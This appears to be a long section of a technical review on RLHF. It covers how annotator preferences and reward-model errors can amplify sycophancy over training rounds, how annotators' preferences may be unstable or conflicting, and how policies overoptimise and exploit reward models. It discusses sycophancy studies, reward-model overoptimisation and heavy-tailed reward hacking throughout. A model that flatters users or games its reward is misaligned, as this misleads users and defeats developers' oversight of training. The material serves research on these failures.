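$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

Here $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. The direction of the change depends only on which mean is higher.

An example adapted from Shapira and colleagues' appendix shows that strong optimisation can reverse that direction. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten correcting answers earn 0, and the exceptionally clear tenth earns 3, so agreement has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.3. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 23% of the time with $\beta = 2$ but only 4% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, because the exponential then gives much more weight to the few excellent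 corrections. Similarly, a few very persuasive agreeing answers could make strong optimisation increase agreement even if corrections had the higher mean reward.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. It multiplies each answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. With $N = 16$, a top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely, so the output comes to consist mostly of the kinds of answer that are common among the highest scores.

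### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, show whether annotators prefer agreement or correction. If annotators choose the agreeing answer with probability $P$, the log-odds of that choice are $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the average of these log-odds over the mixed pairs that the reference policy would produce. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes annotators' choices and the reward model fits them perfectly, the log-odds for each pair equal the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's. The statistic then equals the mean reward gap, so under weak optimisation the policy drifts toward agreement whenever the statistic is positive.

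Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with correcting answers and still become rarer under weak optimisation. For example, suppose all the correcting answers are equally good. Nine in ten agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grossly wrong that it wins 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of these comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer.

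Real choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the statistic still guarantees a positive gap if it exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and every true and predicted probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 1 percentage point, the threshold is 0.11. A 55-to-45 lean gives a statistic of 0.20, which exceeds it. An average error of 2 points doubles the threshold to 0.22, so the same lean no longer guarantees a positive gap.

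### A small lean over twenty rounds

A policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Annotators prefer agreement to correction 55 to 45, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher by $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20. For simplicity, the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects.

With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by $55/45$, from 0.25 to 0.31, a rate of about 23%. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the optimal rate is about 23% in every round, because each new batch of labels gives the same lead of 0.20.

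If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, the odds of agreement grow by the same factor each round. The policy agrees about 65% of the time after 10 rounds and 93% after 20. The annotators' preferences don't change, and 45% of their choices still favor the correction.

The starting rate matters a great deal. A policy that initially agreed in one of every thousand answers would still agree less than 1% of the time after 10 rounds with a moving reference, and about 5% after 20.

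This annotator error is large, so the optimists' point that small errors cause only small losses doesn't apply. Annotators favor agreement by 0.2 in reward. If people who knew the claim was false would choose the correction 95% of the time, they would favor correction by 2.9, so the annotators' reward is off by 3.1.

### Tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using questions from factual test sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

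For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct it. They scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers earned a higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so larger models did no better within that range.

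They then tested whether the tilt predicts behavior by applying best-of-N selection to a different policy. As N grew, the policy agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on prompts where it favored correction. Over all the prompts, the policy also agreed more often after PPO training than before it.

This is good evidence for the second half of the mechanism, in which optimisation enlarges whatever tilt the reward has. The size of the tilt is less certain, because the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different stances, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or for how encouraging the answers sounded. One of their example prompts also asks for the model's favorite color, which leaves hardly anything to correct.

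The scores also mix annotator error with reward-model error. Under the theory, a tilt reflects annotators' choices only when the reward model fits those choices well, and a small model trained on limited data could easily have a tilt of its own. Shapira and colleagues did not ask annotators to compare the same answers. Annotators might favor the corrections, in which case fresh labels would help.

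Shapira and colleagues conjecture that some annotators may pick the more supportive answer out of tact, while others may share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when people label answers to their own prompts, since anyone who writes a false claim into a question probably believes it. The researchers therefore expect such labels to produce more sycophantic policies than labels from independent annotators, but they have not tested this.

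### What annotators choose when a user is wrong

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 human preference comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted which answer people chose in held-out comparisons 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

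No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. A 55-to-45 lean is therefore realistic. But this estimate holds the other features equal and covers all kinds of prompts, including many where the user was right.

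Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and had five crowdworkers judge each one, choosing between a correction with an explanation and an answer that persuasively endorsed the misconception. The researchers had picked the endorsing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, where some of them may have been unable to see the error. They could not look anything up, but they were judging someone else's misconception, which probably made the correction easier to accept.

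The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

Agreeing with the user is often right, so a preference for agreement is an error only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong in three datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data from 2022. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote on pairs of answers. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. An AI grader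 judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
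| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they like agreement in general.

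The large Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the exception. It fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but the comparison doesn't test that conjecture because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and answers.

Even harmless annotator choices can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators will rightly favor agreement, and the reward model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is valid. This would be a reward-model error, which new comparisons on invalid claims could correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the human data, so they can't say how often it happens.

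### Length and formatting

The covariance formula applies to any behavior, including writing long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that annotators across several preference-collection projects have tended to choose the longer answer. The difference in length can be less than 2%. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

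People also quite often choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of Chatbot Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. The researchers searched for such votes, so the set can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Reward models can be much more biased than this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI evaluators favored structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks can also raise the score a reward model gives, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for all three. If annotators care only slightly about such features, most of the reward models' bias is reward-model error. But the figures for people and models come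 from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure that error.

Reward models aren't always biased in the same direction. In tests on school mathematics questions, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it.

A preference for longer answers is hard to classify as annotator error, since people sometimes need a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of separating length from reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats annotator bias as a fixed bonus for an attribute that the developer names in advance, such as length. This makes explicit an assumption behind many corrections, that somebody has to decide which part of a preference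 is the mistake. The paper also warns that correcting for length alone leaves reward models' preference for certain formats in place.

### Annotators under strain

Working conditions could also give annotators a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This would differ from sycophancy about beliefs, because a comforting answer need not endorse any claim. They propose a method for auditing this hypothesis but present no data.

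Averaging over many labels wouldn't remove a bias that strain introduces toward comforting answers, because the bias shifts the average itself. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those labels. The overall rate rises from 50% to 53%, and the comforting answer's reward lead rises from 0 to 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, that lead more than triples the odds that the model gives the comforting answer.

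Annotators who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting prompts may also give correlated labels. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. Independent annotators would produce the same shift if strain affected as many of their labels. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift, because those labels would contain it too.

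Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little concerns people who rank chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study to check whether software can reliably measure comforting language in a model's answers. It would use 200 prompts and three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. To show that strain changes annotators' choices, researchers would need controlled experiments or companies' private records of what each annotator saw and chose.

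### When the tilt favors correction

If reward models favor agreement on 30 to 40% of prompts, they favor correction on most of the rest. On those prompts, each round makes the policy less sycophantic, as the developer wants.

Sharma and colleagues' experiments with Claude 2's reward model are consistent with such a mixture. Best-of-N selection made a policy less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or misattribution of a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the wrong poet's name and to praise arguments the user said they liked. Some of the sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

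How much reassurance the favorable majority offers depends on the strength of the optimisation. Take 100 prompts on which a policy starts out agreeing with false claims 20% of the time. Annotators favor agreement 55 to 45 on 35 of the prompts and favor correction 55 to 45 on the other 65. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that moves every round, the rates of agreement are:

| Rounds | 35 prompts tilted to agreement | 65 prompts tilted to correction | All 100 prompts |
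|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% | 33% |

The average falls slightly at first, then rises toward 35%, because repeated optimisation turns a slight preference on each prompt into near certainty. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 19%. A policy that initially agreed half the time would end up better on average, but would still learn to agree almost always on the 35 bad prompts. Real prompts differ in how strongly annotators lean and how often the policy initially agrees, so the average could move differently.

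A developer may be able to change the tilt itself by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues propose, or by collecting different labels. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative annotators and a better balance of claims would help. But the different prompts and instructions might explain that result just as well as the different annotators, and separating these explanations would require giving the same comparisons to several groups of annotators.

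## The case that there is no fixed human intent to converge on

Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the loop closes the gap between annotators' judgements, $a$, and human intent, $h$. Both assume that $h$ exists and doesn't change. Other researchers doubt this for three independent reasons. Some annotators may have no preference to report. People's preferences may conflict, so no single ranking represents them. And a model may change what people want while it learns from them.

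### Labels without a preference behind them

Annotators have to pick an answer even when they have no opinion. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they found that people answered the same question on some political issues almost at random a few months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels have the same weakness. They place labels on a range from non-attitudes, which are responses from people who have no view, to genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable across occasions and wordings. Constructed preferences fall in between. They carry some information, but people form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they may choose differently when "90% survival" becomes "10% mortality". The paper puts measurement failures, such as an annotator not reading the answer, in a separate category.

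To tell whether an annotator has a settled view or is guessing, a developer can repeat an item weeks later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or compare the annotator's verdicts on related items. Agreement rates between annotators don't show this, because two people who disagree may both have settled views or may both be guessing. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant "informative".

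Ghafouri and colleagues ran such checks on two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers looked for nearly identical prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same answer both times, so in the rest, the scores may differ because the answers did. In 44 of the 65, the answer also came from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Since the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

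In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from PluriHarms alone, apparently from simulated panels of five annotators in which a score of 50 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers split annotators at the median level of inconsistency. In the appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts for panels from the more consistent half and 11 for panels from the less consistent half, but they do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

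"Inconsistency" here means the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt on the theme at 95 is more consistent than someone who carefully distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for a method. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to vary. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it is weak evidence that the excluded people lacked real preferences. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

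Annotators who have no view and guess at random do limited harm, as careless mistakes do. If 80% of the annotators who have a view prefer answer A to answer B, and half of all labels are coin flips, A still wins 65% of comparisons, though its reward lead falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

Constructed preferences can do more damage. One wording of the guidelines might lead 60% of annotators to choose A, while another, equally reasonable wording leads 60% to choose B. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time under the first wording and 2% under the second. The loop converges in both cases, but if annotators had no preference before they read the question, neither result is the one they wanted.

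### One score for people who disagree

Now suppose everyone has a stable preference. A developer who pools comparisons from many people usually ignores who made each choice and fits one reward to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and works out what the fitted reward represents.

Take a question about coping with a serious diagnosis and three possible answers. A is frank, B is gentle, and C mainly refers the person to a doctor. Three groups rank them differently:

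| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Suppose answer A beats B in 65% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%. Averaged over its two rivals, B wins 55% of the time, A 52.5% and C 42.5%. This average win rate is a version of the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers in this order, assuming unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random. B therefore gets the highest reward although 65% of people prefer A to it. B's reward is only about 0.07 higher than A's, but if the penalty for departing from the starting model is very weak ($\beta = 0.01$) and that model gives all three answers equal probability, the optimal policy would choose B 99.9% of the time.

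In iterated RLHF, the current policy supplies the answers that annotators compare, so pairs aren't drawn uniformly. Once the policy nearly always gives B, most comparisons between different answers include B. A beats B, so the next reward model ranks A highest. When A dominates, C beats it, and when C dominates, B beats it. If the developer uses only the latest labels, updates the reference policy each round and still samples every answer occasionally, the policy can cycle through the three answers indefinitely, even though no annotator has changed their mind or made a mistake.

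Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by dropping the single score. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, without assuming that each answer has a reward of its own, and then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

In the example, this policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and each answer wins half its comparisons against that mixture. If a majority preferred one answer to each of the others, the policy would always give that answer. Practical versions usually add a KL penalty. The loop has a fixed point again, in the sense that no other policy would win more than half its comparisons against this one. But each group in the example would rather have its favorite answer every time than a random draw.

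Both rules also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are wealthier and lose 1 unit of benefit from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Including the information has an average benefit of 3.2, yet 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Pooling does rank answers by average benefit if individual variation around that average is independent and follows the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. That assumption is plausible when the variation comes from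 careless mistakes, but not when it comes from real differences in who benefits, as with Pell Grants.

Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If a quarter of the group that likes A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 50% and A would win.

The 2022 Anthropic data contain a conflict of this kind, since annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of jailbreaks. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then fitted a distribution of scores to each answer, instead of a single score, and judged answers by its low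 end. This reduced the rate to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by only 2 percentage points, without using any record of which instructions the annotators had followed. The method avoids answers that people would dispute, so it suits safety questions better than questions where someone will object to every useful answer.

### Alternating between conflicting preferences

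When people's picks become the next model's training data, as Ferbach and colleagues showed, the model narrows to the outputs with the highest reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, ask what happens when two groups with different rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, do the picking. The first group makes each choice with probability $q$ and the second group makes the rest. With many candidates per choice, one round changes the model's distribution to

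$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

The denominators help preserve diversity. As the first group's favorite outputs become rare, the average of $e^{r_1}$ falls, so that group's choices raise the probability of the remaining favorites by a larger factor. Falahati and colleagues prove that the model keeps producing both groups' favorites, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, if the two groups' favorites are far enough apart, all other outputs become less common in every round, and each new model fits the chosen outputs exactly.

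The separation matters a great deal. Consider just two answers, with each group preferring its own by a reward lead of $\Delta$. Solving for the point where the shares stop changing gives the first answer a final share of

$$\frac{q\,(e^{\Delta}+1)-1}{e^{\Delta}-1}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A group that makes 30% of the choices ends up with 28% of the output if $\Delta$ is 3, but only 7% if $\Delta$ is 1. With $\Delta = 1$, the answer preferred by a group that makes fewer than 27% of the choices disappears altogether. Strong preferences can thus survive in a minority, while mild ones may not.

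Experiments with CIFAR-10 pictures fit this pattern. Falahati and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the outputs spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 when every picture belongs to one class and 2.3 when all ten are equally common. It was 1.10 when two preferences had equal influence, but only 0.04 when the split was 30–70, about the same as the 0.03 for a single preference. They also retrained the small language model GPT-2 with two target lengths for its text, and the lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

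When the groups' favorites are very well separated, the mixture also satisfies the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise that is unrelated to Nash learning. But a user from one group still sometimes gets the other group's favorite answer, and somebody has to set $q$. Alternation preserves several targets but doesn't determine which one a particular user should get.

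### When the model changes what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward depend on a person's state of mind, which includes their beliefs and moods as well as their preferences. The system's actions can change that state, so the same action may be good by the standards of one state and bad by those of another. The developer has to choose which state's standards to apply.

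In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, the totals over five steps are:

| Whose standards apply | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | +300 | 0 |
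| Bob at the end | +500 | 0 |

The system should never show Bob conspiracy theories if it is judged by his initial preferences, but should always show them if it is judged by his final ones. Initial preferences aren't a safe default, because if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, satisfying them means keeping him one. Judging by what he would want on reflection could then mean no longer showing him the theories, against both his initial and his final wishes.

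To use a reflective standard, someone must decide which kind of reflection counts. Carroll and colleagues call any objective that treats one state of mind as the correct judge a "privileged reward", and $h$ is one. The mathematics doesn't identify which state is correct. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with lessons that Bob finds tedious until he becomes good at them, the same numbers would describe influence that many people would welcome.

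Respecting initial preferences does not prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to judging by final preferences, because annotators give their verdict after reading the answer. An answer that wins them over by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving something out is still rewarded in full. The comparison is loose for a paid annotator who only reads two answers, since that person has little time to change. It fits better when people use an assistant for months and their own feedback trains it.

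In that setting, fresh labels may not help, because people whom the system has already changed can sincerely ask for more of the same. The gap between $a$ and $h$ would then close because $h$ had moved toward the policy, and a survey of satisfied users would not detect the problem.

The researchers compared eight objectives and found that each either permits questionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious ones accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind, which for Bob rules out everything except doing nothing. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when.

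### What an annotator's verdict is for

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. The meaning of this split depends on why the developer asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide evidence, and those who exercise authority.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, they stand in for designers who lack the time to decide every case. When annotators split 60% to 40%, both groups are guessing what the designers would say, and the designers can overrule either. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers and chose annotators by how well they agreed with the developers' own labels. The loop has converged when the policy does what the designers would have chosen,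 which they can check by labelling a sample themselves.

If annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, convergence means reaching the truth. A 60–40 split gives some support to the majority answer, but one pharmacist's answer may be better evidence than the whole panel's. Annotators can also provide evidence about a community's views, such as which words it finds offensive. In that case the 60–40 split is itself the finding, and a policy that gave the majority answer 98% of the time would misrepresent the community, however closely it followed the reward.

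Under the authority model, annotators decide a question that no independent standard settles, as a legislature might. Their decision counts because they are a representative sample of the population, so excluding annotators who disagree with the designers would undermine its authority. The loop converges when the policy complies with the decision. A later panel could decide the opposite without either panel being wrong. Annotator error, defined as a difference from $h$, has no clear meaning under this model, although a panel can still be unrepresentative or badly informed.

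The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 60–40 split into a reward lead of 0.41, whatever the annotators' role. Guidelines often don't specify that role either. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that they could have answered by company policy, their own convictions or community standards. A reward fitted to a mixture of all three has no obvious target. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions, each with annotators, instructions and an aggregation method suited to its purpose. Someone would still have to decide how to weight the dimensions when they conflict.

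### Questions with an agreed answer

Nearly everyone who understood the question would, on reflection, want a model to say that there are 538 US presidential electors. The answer doesn't depend on whom the developer asks, and neither does whether a program runs or a summary contradicts its source. The sceptics largely accept this. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences, and Coyne treats factual accuracy as a matter of evidence. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, some situations have a policy that is best by the standards of every state of mind, so nobody has to choose between those standards.

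This reply applies to parts of answers more often than to whole ones. Two answers that both give 538 may differ in length, tone and how much they explain, and people can reasonably disagree about all of these. Who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but Coyne argues that deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or decline to answer calls for democratic input. None of these papers estimates what share of the comparisons used in training has an agreed answer.

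Where a fixed human intent exists, optimists and pessimists still disagree about whether models converge on it. In the pessimists' main example, a user makes a false claim, and annotators may reward the wrong answer even though $h$ is clear. On tone, offensiveness or contested advice, a developer has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can measure whether the policy is approaching it.

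## Whether labelling fresh outputs repairs or entrenches reward-model errors

Optimists expect fresh labels to bring the reward model's scores, $r_t$, closer to what annotators would say, $a$. Researchers can test this part of the argument without deciding whether the annotators are right. They use a large reward model in place of the annotators and treat its scores as the gold reward. They then train a smaller proxy reward model on the large model's labels, train a policy against the proxy, and track the policy's scores under both reward models.

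Since 2022, experiments of this kind have measured overoptimisation in a single round. Few have covered multiple rounds, and the results of the two main ones appear to conflict. In one, retraining on new answers made the reward model steadily more accurate. In the other, the policy settled on poor answers even though the reward model was repeatedly retrained on them.

### Overoptimisation in a single round

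At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

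They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. If the initial policy's gold score counts as zero, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \lambda d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \lambda \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. (Gao and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$, but here $\beta$ already stands for the KL coefficient.) With best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\lambda$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\lambda - 1}$ and returns to zero when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell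 when the gold score has peaked or returned to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\lambda$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting the distance without improving the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

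Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold score then rises by half of any gain in the proxy score, so it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but the proxy might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Fresh labels on such answers should repair this kind of error.

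Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of comparisons between summaries, using DPO and two related methods. The quality of the models' summaries, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same rise and fall, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. With DPO, a model's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

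Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, their law explains 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes. Overoptimisation in a single round is therefore well established, at least when the gold reward comes from a model.

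### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can completely fail to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

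Suppose the reward model overrates a fraction $1/t^2$ of the initial policy's answers by more than $t$, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A policy that raises their frequency to one in a thousand gains at least about 1 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion answers to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00001. The policy can therefore get a very high proxy score while almost all its answers, and hence its average quality, stay the same. If errors above $t$ had a frequency of $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 however extreme the errors were, so the KL penalty would limit this exploitation.

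Fresh labels would be slow to correct heavy-tailed errors. A batch of 1,000 pairwise comparisons between the policy's answers would contain about two answers of a kind the policy gives once in a thousand samples, and almost certainly none of a kind it gives once in a million.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem to have this problem. They had an open chat model write 16,000 answers, and the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normally distributed. Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings that the reward model would score very highly. Using their best string in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They expect that future reward sources could have heavier tails, and note that capping the reward would remove the problem.

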